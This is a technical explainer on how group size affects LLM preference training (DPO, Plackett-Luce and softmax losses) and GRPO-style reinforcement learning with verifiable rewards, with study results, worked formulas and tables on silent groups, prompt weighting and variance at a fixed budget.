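The best-against-worst pair of eight responses contains about two-thirds of the information in the full ranking, and six times as much as a random pair. This helps explain why it was a strong baseline for Leng and colleagues. At K = 16 the pair contains only 45 percent of the information, so a group loss can improve on it more when groups are large.

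### When the worst response is too bad

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of pair as K grows. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from four models, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored response to each prompt. Raising K from two to five responses increased the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models, by 0.9 to 13.4 points. DPO trained on two responses per prompt in both cases, so the improvement came only from choosing the pair from more responses.

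With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 45.2 percent with five responses to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. Ordinary scorer error can't explain the decline, because in the model above the true gap between the best and worst responses, $2\rho\, m_K$, keeps growing with K.

To locate the problem, Xiao and colleagues trained on pairs from different points in the score distribution. These are the results for 400 responses, with the highest-scored one always as the chosen response:

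| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 28.4 |

The lowest-scored responses cause the problem. In a normal distribution, only about nine of 400 responses score more than two standard deviations below the mean, but avoiding those nine improves the result by 7 points. By contrast, replacing the highest-scored response with one two standard deviations above the mean changed the result by only 1.6 points when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean. The model also learned little from pairs of nearly equal responses.

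Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. They also say that the sigmoid in the DPO loss flattens as the reward gap widens, which weakens the training signal. But the sigmoid's input is the difference in implicit scores, which starts at zero for every pair, whatever the reward model's scores. A more likely reason is that the worst of 400 responses is bad in some unusual way, such as being garbled or in the wrong language, so the policy can separate the pair without learning what makes a good answer better than a decent one.

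Rare but large scoring errors would have a similar effect. Suppose the reward model scores one response in 100 far too low. A group of five contains such a response 5 percent of the time, a group of 60 about 45 percent of the time, and a group of 400 almost always. In a group of 400, the lowest-scored response would therefore usually be an ordinary one with a wrong score. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because they include no independent check of the lowest scores.

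As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose choosing the best of all K responses but rejecting the worst of only five. Performance then rose steadily up to K = 200 on three of the four models, and on the fourth it slipped only between K = 100 and K = 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean, although on average it is only 1.16 standard deviations below. The rule may work anyway because, in the table, performance was about the same for rejected responses anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it.

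### When the group contains copies

Mistakes by the scorer affect pairwise and softmax losses alike. Similar responses are a particular problem for the softmax, because it fixes the odds between two responses by their scores alone:

$$\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_B}}=e^{r_A-r_B}$$

The other responses cancel, so adding one can't change the odds between A and B. This assumption is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

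Suppose people prefer A to B two to one, and the group also contains a copy of A. The softmax weights are 2, 2 and 1, so the Plackett-Luce model predicts that A wins 40 percent of the time, the copy 40 percent and B 20 percent. But people who treat A and its copy as one option will choose one of them two-thirds of the time. If they pick between the two at random, each of the three responses wins a third of the time. A winner softmax fitted to these labels gives A and B the same score, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error. If the group contains a second copy of A, the fitted softmax gives B a higher weight than A, by three to two.

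Splitting the winner labels into pairs doesn't help, because B beats A in as many labels as A beats B. With full rankings, two-thirds of the judges put both copies above B and one-third put B first, so A beats B two to one in the resulting pairs, and the all-pairs loss recovers the right odds. The Plackett-Luce loss overshoots, with a best fit of $1+\sqrt3$ (about 2.7) to one, because it counts the second copy's win over B as separate evidence. The Plackett-Luce loss extracts slightly more information when its model of the judge is right, but here the all-pairs loss is more accurate.

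In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) produced this failure in a reward model. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. A third model call simulated the annotators, asking for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one otherwise. When each training example had one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test pairs. When each example had one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50 percent. The simulated annotators still chose an informative answer about 70 percent of the time, but those wins were split among three answers, so each won about 23 percent of the time, against 30 percent for the short answer.

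The imbalance in that experiment was deliberate, but sampling from a model can also create one. Xu and colleagues analyse a case with two kinds of response and two kinds of people, each of whom likes one kind and is indifferent between responses of that kind. The winner softmax favours a kind if its win rate in groups containing both kinds exceeds its average share of the responses in those groups. If the model writes the first kind 80 percent of the time, that kind needs the support of more than 50 percent of people when K = 2, 60 percent when K = 3, 66 percent when K = 4 and 76 percent when K = 8. With groups of eight, the loss would favour the second kind even if 70 percent of people preferred the first, because the model already writes the first so often.

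The experiment doesn't show how often real labels cause such reversals, because its annotators were simulated and pure opposition of this kind is an extreme case. The problem also arises without exact copies. In a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), training on preferences between two options favoured the one that most people preferred, but adding a third option made the trained policy switch to the other of the original two.

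### When several responses are equally good

A winner label can mislead even when no response in the group is a copy of another. Suppose four of eight responses are equally good, the other four are bad, and the judge picks one of the good ones at random. At the start of training, the winner softmax pushes the winner up by 7/8 and every other response down by 1/8, including the other three good ones.

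If many judges labelled the same group, the noise would average out. Each good response would win a quarter of the time, for an average push of +1/8, and each bad one would get −1/8. But most groups get only one label, and the policy may train on that label several times. MPO, the loss from Gupta and colleagues that raises the good set's total probability, gives these same average pushes from a single label, whichever good response won.

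Contrasting a good set of responses with a bad set works only if the good set is right. Gupta and colleagues put responses that score above the group's mean in the good set and the rest in the bad set. If four responses scored 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7, two would be labelled good and two bad, although the differences may be noise. Their weighted version reduces this problem by giving more influence to responses far from the mean, which are less likely to be in the wrong set. But this weighting may become less safe as groups grow. With 400 responses, Xiao and colleagues got worse results from rejecting the lowest-scored response than from rejecting one between the mean and two standard deviations below it.

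Letting judges declare a tie would avoid some false labels. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained annotators and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs of responses and could call a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5 percent. For the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other did not. If the judges had been forced to choose, many of these ties would have become apparent preferences.

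### Can judges rank a long list?

So far we have assumed that the judge is equally reliable at every group size. But ranking eight long answers is harder than comparing two, and annotators often disagree even on pairs. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, annotators agreed on 70 percent of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86 percent when judging harmlessness. If two judges see the same underlying quality with independent normal errors, 70 percent agreement corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.77 for each.

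Such figures can make judges look worse than they are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) studied model judges using a simulation and two collections of human-rated texts. They found that inconsistent verdicts were concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm to the overall ranking. Similarly, if a judge mistakenly labels the runner-up as the winner, that response is usually almost as good as the best one, although the winner softmax then pushes the best response down.

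In several studies, people were mostly more consistent when they compared two items than when they scored items individually. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), in which participants judged computer-generated gestures, the reliability coefficient was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for a rating scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a similar result for experts judging aesthetics. One problem was that the experts used the scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of ratings at the ends of the scale ranging from 10 to 81 percent. In seven experiments with online workers, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* found that subtracting one item's score from another's often gave a noisier comparison than asking for the comparison directly.

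Whether model judges are more accurate when they score responses separately or compare them depends on the model. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 labelled pairs, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was right 88.0 percent of the time when it scored responses separately and 90.5 percent when it picked the better of two. Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3 percent of the time with separate scores but at most 74.2 percent when picking the better response. They suggest that a judge must be more capable to benefit from seeing two responses at once. If so, judging a list of eight would require an even more capable model.

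The closest evidence on lists comes from *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), in which a model judge ranked whole pools of answers. The judge was scored on how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, and it did worse on questions that the answering model rarely got right. This held even when every list had two correct answers and six incorrect ones, so a shortage of correct answers can't be the whole reason. Wrong answers to hard questions are probably more convincing. A developer would also most want a large group for these questions, because a small one may contain no correct answer.

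None of these studies gives the same judges the same responses both as pairs and as a long list. Collecting such data from people is expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tests whether judges contradict themselves, estimates that repeating its checks with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

The formula $\rho\, m_K$ shows how much reliability a judge can lose before a larger group stops helping. A judge's correlation could fall from 0.5 on pairs to 0.27 on lists of four, and the winner would still be as good on average as the winner of a pair. This margin shrinks as groups grow. A 28 percent fall in the correlation cancels the gain from going from four responses to eight, and a 19 percent fall cancels the gain from going from eight to 16.

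## How large must groups be when answers can be checked automatically?

For many mathematics and programming tasks, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it. Labels then cost almost nothing, and nobody has to rank a long list, so most of the problems with large groups from the previous section disappear. Generating the responses becomes the main expense. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of the most widely used methods in this setting. Developers usually use groups of 8 or 16 responses, mostly by convention.

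### How GRPO turns rewards into an update

A right answer to a problem that the policy nearly always solves carries little news, while a right answer to one that it usually fails is worth reinforcing. To tell them apart, a method needs an estimate of the reward to expect. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) get it from a *critic*, a second network that developers train alongside the policy. GRPO has no critic and uses the rest of the group instead. It gives response $i$ the *advantage*

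$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\text{sd}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and sd the standard deviation of the group's K rewards. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ of the $K$ responses are right. The mean reward is then $k/K$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. Each right response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(K-k)/k}$, and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(K-k)}$. In a group of eight, a single right response has an advantage of 2.65. If seven are right, each of the seven has an advantage of 0.38.

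As before, let $g_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log probability, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the mean gradients of the right and the wrong responses. (GRPO usually divides each gradient by the length of the response, which doesn't affect the argument.) The update is the average of $A_ig_i$ over the group:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}A_i\,g_i=\frac{k}{K}\sqrt{\frac{K-k}{k}}\;\bar g_+-\frac{K-k}{K}\sqrt{\frac{k}{K-k}}\;\bar g_-=\text{sd}\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

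The two coefficients are equal, and both simplify to $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. GRPO therefore moves the weights toward the average right response and away from the average wrong one, in a step whose size equals the standard deviation it divides by. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this identity for groups of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The identity is exact only for the first update on a fresh batch. In later updates on the same responses, GRPO also limits how far each token's probability can move.

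For a pair with one right and one wrong response, GRPO's update is $\tfrac12(g_+-g_-)$. A DPO step on the same pair has the same direction, but it shrinks as the right response's implicit score rises relative to the wrong one's. GRPO scales its step by the rewards alone, but it soon discards the pair and draws new responses. For larger groups at the start of training, when all implicit scores are zero, the all-pairs loss over right-wrong pairs, the averaged softmax of Leng and colleagues, and MPO all move the parameters along $\bar g_+-\bar g_-$, as GRPO does. At that point they differ from GRPO only in how much weight they give to each prompt.

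### Groups with nothing to compare

If all K responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group is silent. For a prompt that the policy solves with probability $p$, K independent responses are all right with probability $p^K$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{silent})=p^K+(1-p)^K$$

| Success rate | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
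| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 68% | 17% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 5% or 95% | 90% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. By their calculation, 59 percent of groups would be silent at K = 4, 44 percent at K = 8, 32 percent at K = 16 and 17 percent at K = 64. Drawing groups from the recorded attempts gave almost the same figures up to K = 16. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2 percent, and Bay and Yearick count these problems as silent at any group size. This count is slightly too high, because a problem with a 1 percent success rate has a 53 percent chance of 64 straight failures.

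These rates overstate the waste from small groups, because a pair without a training signal wastes only two responses, compared with 16 for a group of 16. Suppose a prompt has a 5 percent success rate and we sample 16 responses. One group of 16 has a 56 percent chance of containing both right and wrong answers. If we split the same responses into eight pairs, the chance that at least one pair is mixed is 55 percent. On hard prompts, then, the split hardly affects whether the policy learns anything. It matters on medium prompts, because at a 50 percent success rate half of all pairs provide no signal, while a group of 16 almost always provides one.

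A common remedy is the *dynamic sampling* of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full. This requires generating more responses, especially as training succeeds, because the policy gets every answer right on more of the prompts.

### Training with two responses per prompt

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *It Takes Two* that two responses, the fewest GRPO can compare, are nearly enough. They hold that a group mainly supplies contrasts between right and wrong answers, which a pair can do. On the usual view, a group serves to estimate the expected reward, and the average of two rewards is a very poor estimate.

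Wu and colleagues argue that subtracting the gradient of a wrong response from that of a right one reduces noise in the update. Two responses by the same model to the same prompt have a lot in common, so their gradients should overlap, and the subtraction cancels part of the variation they share. If the two gradients, $g_+$ for the right response and $g_-$ for the wrong one, have a correlation of $\rho$, subtracting the best multiple of $g_-$ from $g_+$ leaves $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $g_+$. But GRPO always subtracts $g_-$ exactly once. When both gradients are equally noisy, this leaves $2(1-\rho)$ of the variance, so it reduces noise only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues expect a substantial correlation but report no measurement of it.

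The experiment compared K = 2 with K = 16 on three models: Qwen2.5-Math in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. The training problems came from two public collections, MATH and DAPO-Math, with about 7,500 problems from each. Every run went through its problems ten times and used 512 responses per update, either 16 for each of 32 prompts or two for each of 256. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks with 32 attempts per problem, the accuracies were:

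| Model and training problems | Before | K = 2 | K = 16 | Hours, K = 2 | Hours, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs achieve 98.1 percent of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5 percent of the responses and 21 percent of the training time. The first figure includes accuracy the models already had before training. Over the five runs, average accuracy rose from 22.4 to 38.3 with pairs and to 39.4 with groups of 16, so pairs kept about 94 percent of the improvement. For the DeepSeek model, which was the strongest before training, they kept 85 percent, which is still a good result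 for an eighth of the responses.

The design makes it hard to say how much of this is due to the pairs. Both settings used each problem ten times, so the K = 2 runs generated 150,000 responses and the K = 16 runs 1.2 million. Every update used 512 responses, so the K = 2 runs also made an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate eightfold to compensate. The main results don't include a K = 16 run that stopped after 150,000 responses. Such a run might have matched the pairs if the last million responses added little. Pairs might also have overtaken groups of 16 if the K = 2 runs had continued to 1.2 million responses.

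A longer run on MATH comes closer to that second possibility. Wu and colleagues replaced silent pairs with new ones, as DAPO does, and the pairs then scored higher than standard GRPO with K = 16 in less time. But the K = 16 run didn't use this resampling, which could explain the improvement. They also compared K = 2, 4, 8 and 16 in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, again with the number of passes fixed. All four runs improved along similar curves, and those with more responses earned higher rewards in training. On the test problems, the runs with K = 4 and K = 8 lagged slightly behind their training rewards, which Wu and colleagues explain only tentatively.

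One would expect pairs to do worse than larger groups on hard problems. Wu and colleagues respond with a calculation like the one above, in which 16 attempts have the same chance of success however they are divided. They add that pairs do better if the policy improves between one pair and the next. But the calculation assumes an equal total number of attempts, and in the experiment each problem got 20 attempts in the K = 2 runs and 160 in the K = 16 runs. If the success rate on a problem had stayed at 5 percent, the chance that no group contained both correct and incorrect answers, leaving nothing to learn from, would be 37 percent for ten pairs and less than 0.1 percent for ten groups of 16.

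The benchmark scores loosely fit this. AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, was the hardest test for most of these models. In four of the five comparisons, the model trained on pairs solved a smaller share of its problems at least once in 32 attempts. The largest drop, from 56.4 to 46.8 percent for the DeepSeek model, amounts to about three problems.

### Does group size change only the noise?

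In GRPO with division by the standard deviation, the group size K affects the average update as well as its variance. Wu and colleagues say that K affects only the variance, but their own Proposition 5.1 contradicts this. In a pair, a right answer has an advantage of 1 if the other answer is wrong and 0 if the other is also right, so its expected advantage is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is right. In a very large group, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantage of a right answer approaches $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Wu and colleagues describe the difference as a scaling factor and leave open whether it is beneficial. The factor depends on $p$, which varies from prompt to prompt, so no single learning rate can cancel it.

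The effect is easiest to see in the average size of the step, which is $p(1-p)$ for pairs and approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for very large groups. The table gives the weight of a prompt relative to one that the policy solves half the time, with exact values for K = 16 from the binomial distribution:

| Success rate | K = 2 | K = 16 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
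| 5% or 95% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A prompt with a 5 percent success rate has 1.7 times as much relative weight in groups of 16 as in pairs. Increasing the group size K in GRPO therefore shifts the training emphasis toward hard and easy prompts. This shift may have contributed to the AIME results, but so may the smaller number of responses.

The claim does hold for Dr.GRPO, the variant without the division. Its advantage is simply $r_i-\bar r$, its step is $\text{sd}^2(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$, and the average of $\text{sd}^2$ is

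$$\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\,p(1-p)$$

The factor that depends on K is the same for every prompt, so group size doesn't change the relative weights. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for the whole update in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, showing that subtracting the group's mean scales the expected gradient by $1-1/K$ without changing its direction. In a mixed pair, the standard deviation is always one half, so at K = 2 GRPO and Dr.GRPO differ only in learning rate. Going from 16 responses to two in GRPO therefore makes the update noisier and also changes the weighting of prompts to that of Dr.GRPO.

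The extra noise has a limit. Most of a long answer's gradient has nothing to do with whether the answer is right, so treat the gradients as random vectors unrelated to the rewards. For a fixed total number of responses, the variance that they add to the update, after correcting for the factor $1-1/K$, is then proportional to

$$\frac{K}{K-1}$$

This factor is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for K = 4, 1.14 for K = 8 and 1.07 for K = 16. Pairs need at most twice as many responses as very large groups to reduce this noise to the same level, and groups of eight do almost as well as very large ones. The same factor appeared in the bounds for winner-only feedback, where it also limited the benefit of large groups to twofold.

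Wu and colleagues argue that pairs are no noisier than larger groups if the batch contains enough additional prompts to keep the number of responses constant. Their proof treats every response in the batch as an independent contribution. However, each reward is also used to compute the advantages of the other responses in its group, and this dependence produces the factor of up to two. The additional prompts have the separate benefit of making the batch more varied.

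### A formula for group size

Bay and Yearick turn the dependence on $p$ into a rule for choosing K. They ask how large a group must be before GRPO's average step on a prompt comes close to the step of an infinitely large group. The ratio of the two is

$$\varphi=\frac{E[\text{sd}]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\approx1-\frac{1}{8K\,p(1-p)}$$

The approximation comes from the shape of the function $f(m)=\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, where $m$ is the share of right answers in the group. The function curves downward, so chance variation in $m$ lowers its average. The reduction is about half the curvature, $\tfrac14(p(1-p))^{-3/2}$, times the variance of $m$, which is $p(1-p)/K$. This gives $1/(8K\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, and dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the last term above. To keep the shortfall below $\varepsilon$, a developer needs

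$$K\ge\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}$$

With a shortfall of 5 percent, the formula asks for ten responses at a 50 percent success rate and 53 at 5 percent. It underestimates the requirement for extreme prompts because it leaves out silent groups. Bay and Yearick also calculated the exact requirements:

| Success rate | K for 90% of the full step | K for 95% | K for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
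| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

Using the same K for every prompt therefore produces more responses than necessary for prompts of medium difficulty and too few for very easy or very hard ones. Methods that adapt the number of responses to each prompt try to correct this.

Bay and Yearick tested the formulas in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and no language model. Each prompt had one adjustable number that set its success rate, with starting values from Big-Math, and training ran for 150 steps with K = 8. The share of silent groups followed the formula almost perfectly ($R^2=0.999$) and rose as the simulated policy mastered more prompts. Prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent accounted for 17.0 percent of GRPO's total step size, compared with 24.7 percent for Big-Math in the limit of very large groups. On the quarter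 of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 0.99 and Dr.GRPO reached 0.88. DAPO was the fastest, but it sampled 3.5 times as many responses.

Such close agreement is unsurprising because the simulated prompts satisfy the formulas' assumptions. For instance, learning on one prompt did not affect the others in the simulation, whereas a language model can get better at hard problems by practising on medium ones. GRPO's lead over Dr.GRPO may also reflect larger steps, since sd is at least twice $\text{sd}^2$ in every mixed group.

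More importantly, the rule doesn't measure how well a policy learns. Under the rule, pairs reach only 50 percent of the full step on prompts the policy solves half the time, and 22 percent on prompts it solves 5 percent of the time, yet pairs did almost as well as groups of 16 in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A higher learning rate makes up for a step that is half as large on every prompt, but not for a shift in relative weight between prompts. Bay and Yearick leave open whether the extra weight on hard prompts leads to better models, and the rule doesn't apply to developers who use Dr.GRPO. Reproducing GRPO's large-group weighting on hard prompts therefore takes about 70 responses, but a policy can still learn to solve those prompts with a smaller group.

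### Equal numbers of responses

Wei and colleagues compared a few large groups with many small ones while holding the total number of responses fixed, although they measured the direction of the update and not the performance of a trained model. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at two points in its mathematics training, and small simulated robots at two points in theirs. For each, they estimated the true gradient of the average reward from a very large sample. They then drew batches of a fixed size, divided them into groups of different sizes, and computed the cosine between GRPO's update and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

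With 4,096 responses per batch, K = 16 was within 0.015 of the best group size in every setting. In the mathematics task, it was within 0.02 of the best at every batch size. Varying K near 16 therefore made little difference, as one would expect if the benefit of less noise within each group roughly offsets the loss of variety across prompts.

Three features of the set-up limit what one can conclude about very hard problems. Wei and colleagues had kept only problems that a related model solved in one to four of five attempts, so few prompts were of the kind for which Bay and Yearick recommend 70 responses. The mathematics measurement used 1,024 prompts, each at most once per batch, which ruled out groups of two at the largest batch size. The target was the gradient of the average success rate, which has the same weighting as Dr.GRPO, so any extra emphasis that GRPO puts on hard prompts counts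 as error.

PPO with a critic can learn from a single response per prompt, so it doesn't need a group. Wei and colleagues compared this with GRPO, using the same number of responses per update and the same number of updates. In mathematics, with 16 responses per update, GRPO with groups of four averaged 43.3 over five benchmarks, while three versions of PPO averaged 44.3 to 45.2. With 4,096 responses per update, GRPO with groups of 16 averaged 48.1, and the PPO versions averaged 46.9 to 48.2. The PPO versions differ in how heavily they rely on the critic's predictions, and the one that relied on them most fell behind at large batch sizes.

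The pattern was similar for a 4-billion-parameter model trained to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. GRPO used groups of 16 throughout. With 128 responses per update, it scored 29.1, against 32.0 and 33.8 for two versions of PPO. With 2,048, all three were within 0.6 points of one another. Each setting had only one training run. PPO's critic takes extra computing power, and at the largest batch size GRPO reached the same score with 18 to 29 percent less computing power than PPO. But one version of PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing power. So when responses are scarce, using a critic instead of groups may save computing power.

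These comparisons differ in what they hold fixed:

| Comparison | Total responses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| K = 2 and K = 16, mathematics training | 8 times as many for K = 16 | K = 16 ahead by 1.0 point on average |
| K = 2, 4, 8 and 16 without division by sd | In proportion to K | Similar curves, with higher training reward for more responses |
| Various K, direction of the update | Equal | K = 16 within 0.015 of the best cosine at 4,096 responses per batch |
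| K = 1 with a critic and K = 16 without, terminal tasks | Equal | Critic ahead with small batches, a tie with the largest |

Only the last two rows hold the number of responses fixed, and neither comes from training language models that differ only in group size. The evidence that K = 16 is a reasonable choice at a fixed budget therefore comes from gradients, while the runs that suggest K = 2 is nearly as good had unequal budgets.

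### A softmax in place of the average

GRPO pushes every right response in a group up by the same amount and every wrong one down by the same amount. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proposes to replace this with a softmax, in a method called ConSPO. Like LPO, ConSPO compares the responses of a fresh group with one another, but it contrasts each right response with the wrong ones and has no target distribution. The score of a response is its average log probability per token,

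$$s_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. There is no reference model in this score. For a group with right responses $P$ and wrong responses $N$, training minimises

$$L=-\frac{\tau}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{(s_i-m)/\tau}}{e^{(s_i-m)/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This is the averaged softmax that Leng and colleagues used, with a different score and an added margin $m$. The margin grows from zero to 0.01 over the first 30 percent of training, so that the loss still corrects the policy when a right answer is only slightly ahead. The corrections follow the same rule as in the winner softmax, but here they depend on how likely the policy is to write each response. Right answers that the policy is unlikely to write, and wrong ones that it is likely to write, should therefore get the largest corrections.

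ConSPO did better on average than every method in the comparison, on all six models. Most of the training used about 40,000 mathematics problems, always with K = 8 and without silent groups. The table gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks, or four in the case of Llama-3.2-3B:

| Model | Before | GRPO | Best other method | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
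| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | – | 60.2 | – | 63.0 |

The lead over GRPO ranges from 1.8 to 4.4 points. Training the smallest model on a second set of problems produced a similar lead, 44.1 against 39.9. Each method's score comes from its best checkpoint, which raises all the scores somewhat.

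To find out where the gain comes from, the researchers removed or replaced one part of ConSPO at a time on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Replacing the softmax with a plain difference between the mean scores of right and wrong responses lowered the average from 44.4 to 42.7. Keeping the softmax but replacing the log probabilities with GRPO's clipped probability ratios lowered it to 43.4. Removing the margin lowered it to 44.1, and using a constant margin lowered it to 43.9.

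The researchers attribute the 1.7 points for the softmax to its sensitivity to individual scores. Their temperature casts doubt on this, because with $\tau$ set to 10 the softmax treats all the wrong responses in a group almost alike, much as GRPO does. Scores per token lie close together, and even if one wrong response scores 0.5 higher than another, meaning its tokens are on average about 65 percent more probable, its share of the push is only 5 percent larger.

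The weight of each group does change. When the scores are nearly equal, the total push on the right responses is $|N|/(|N|+1)$. With K = 8, that is 0.88 for a group with one right answer, 0.80 for four and 0.50 for seven. GRPO's factors for the same groups are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33. ConSPO thus gives the most weight to hard prompts and the least to easy ones, while GRPO weights hard and easy prompts equally. If the version without the softmax kept GRPO's factors, as its formula suggests, this shift toward hard prompts could explain much of the difference. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base on its hardest test, the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, fit this explanation. The model scored 0.9 before training, 2.6 with GRPO and 8.0 with ConSPO.

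The margin divided by the temperature is 0.001, which changes how strongly training favors a correct response by less than a tenth of a percent. An effect that small could hardly produce a difference of 0.3 or 0.5 points, so differences of about half a point between these runs are probably noise. The lead over GRPO is several times larger than that on every model. All of these runs used K = 8, so they don't show whether a softmax gains more from a larger group than GRPO does.

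## Should a fixed budget buy more responses or more prompts?

With 1,024 responses per update, a developer could sample two for each of 512 prompts or 16 for each of 64. The first option covers eight times as many prompts. The second gives a steadier signal on each prompt, because GRPO and its variants score a response relative to the rest of its group, which in a pair is only one other response. The better option depends on how much the prompts differ and on whether generating responses, labelling them or training on them uses most of the budget.

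### Noise between prompts and within prompts

The ideal update would follow the gradient averaged over all prompts and all the responses the policy might write. A batch gives only an estimate of this gradient, and the estimate has two sources of error. Different prompts pull the weights in different directions, and the batch contains only some of the prompts. Call the variance of the prompts' true gradients $b$, for "between". The group's estimate of its own prompt's gradient is also noisy, with a variance of about $w/(K-1)$, where $w$ stands for "within". The divisor is K−1 instead of K because the group also has to supply the estimate of its prompt's average reward. Averaging over $n$ prompts shrinks both errors:

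$$\text{variance}\approx\frac{b}{n}+\frac{w}{n(K-1)}$$

If the total number of responses is fixed at $N=nK$, then $n=N/K$ and the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(bK+w+\frac{w}{K-1}\Big)$$

The first term grows with K because larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, and the last term shrinks. They balance where $b=w/(K-1)^2$, so the best group size is

$$K=1+\sqrt{w/b}$$

If $w$ is 9 times $b$, the best K is 4, and if it is 225 times $b$, the best K is 16. The table shows the variance for 1,024 responses, relative to the best group size in each case:

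| K | Prompts | w/b = 9 | w/b = 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 64 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 16 | 4.57 | 1.14 |

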